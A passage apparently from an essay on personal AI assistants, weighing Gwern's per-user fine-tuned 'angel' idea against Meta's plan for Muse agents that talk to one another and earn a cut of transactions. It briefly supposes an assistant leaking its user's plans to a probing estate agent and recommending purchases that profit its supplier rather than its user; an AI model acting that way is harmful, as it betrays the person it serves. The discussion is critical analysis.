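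Gwern thinks instructions and stored notes wouldn't be enough for this, because the model itself stays the same however much text it receives about its user. He wants the model's weights to keep changing as it learns about her, and he wants it to choose the questions that would teach it most. Every user would then have a different model. That could reduce the crowding described earlier, since Ruth's and Omar's angels would be less likely to pick the same restaurant than two copies of one assistant. But periodic upgrades to a common underlying model could still give both angels the same faults.

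An assistant that emulates its user is better at resisting absurd requests than plausible ones. Many people would tell an estate agent about their retirement plans if asked, and an accurate copy of them would too. Gwern expects the angel to produce better work than its user does, and it would also need to be more suspicious than she is, which would make it less like her in situations where security matters.

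A model with private facts about its user in its weights would also be hard to correct. If Ruth asked an ordinary assistant to forget her divorce, the harness could delete the note that mentioned it. Removing the same fact from a model's weights might require retraining, and anyone who had already copied the model would still have that fact.

Gwern rates his overall argument only as "possible". It supports giving each assistant a single principal, but that assistant could still talk to others. Ruth's angel could arrange a meeting with Omar's and might protect her secrets better than today's assistants do. The proposal is harder to reconcile with fleet learning, since experience from a million strangers could make an angel less like Ruth. One possible compromise is ShareMem's approach of pooling lessons while keeping preferences private.

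### Zuckerberg's case for linked assistants

Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that the largest opportunity may lie in agents that communicate and work together. 华尔街见闻 reports that he thinks agents may not be a "single-player game". In an interview for Sources, recorded just before Muse's launch in September, he also discussed what happens when Muse agents start interacting.

His company, Meta, advertises that no other agent can reach a user's machine. This is still compatible with assistants dealing with one another, because two sealed machines can exchange messages without either opening its files to the other. Meta would need to add a narrow channel, set rules about what may pass through it, and have Sentinel check both directions.

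Zuckerberg also has a financial reason to want such a channel. He told Sources that Meta plans to take "a very small cut" of transactions, which the businesses involved might pay, so more deals between assistants would mean more revenue. Reece welcomes the move away from advertising, because a company that depends on advertising has to keep people looking at a screen. But a company that earns a share of every sale has a reason to encourage buying. Ruth may be better off keeping her old bicycle, but her assistant might still recommend buying Omar's because its supplier earns nothing if she keeps the old one.

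Meta is better placed than Instinct to build a large network. People can message Muse in WhatsApp and connect it to their Facebook and Instagram accounts, so Meta already has records of who knows whom. It could suggest links between friends without a public directory, and a friend who hadn't installed Muse could answer in the same WhatsApp chat. That would ease the shortage of early users, which most new networks fail to overcome.

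The private version of Muse that Meta has promised would make it harder to find an hour when two users are both free, because Meta's ordinary servers couldn't read their calendars to compare them. The users' agents would have to exchange proposals or use cryptography, much as assistants from rival companies would. Once they could do that, Meta would have little technical reason to exclude other companies' assistants, though it would still have a commercial one.
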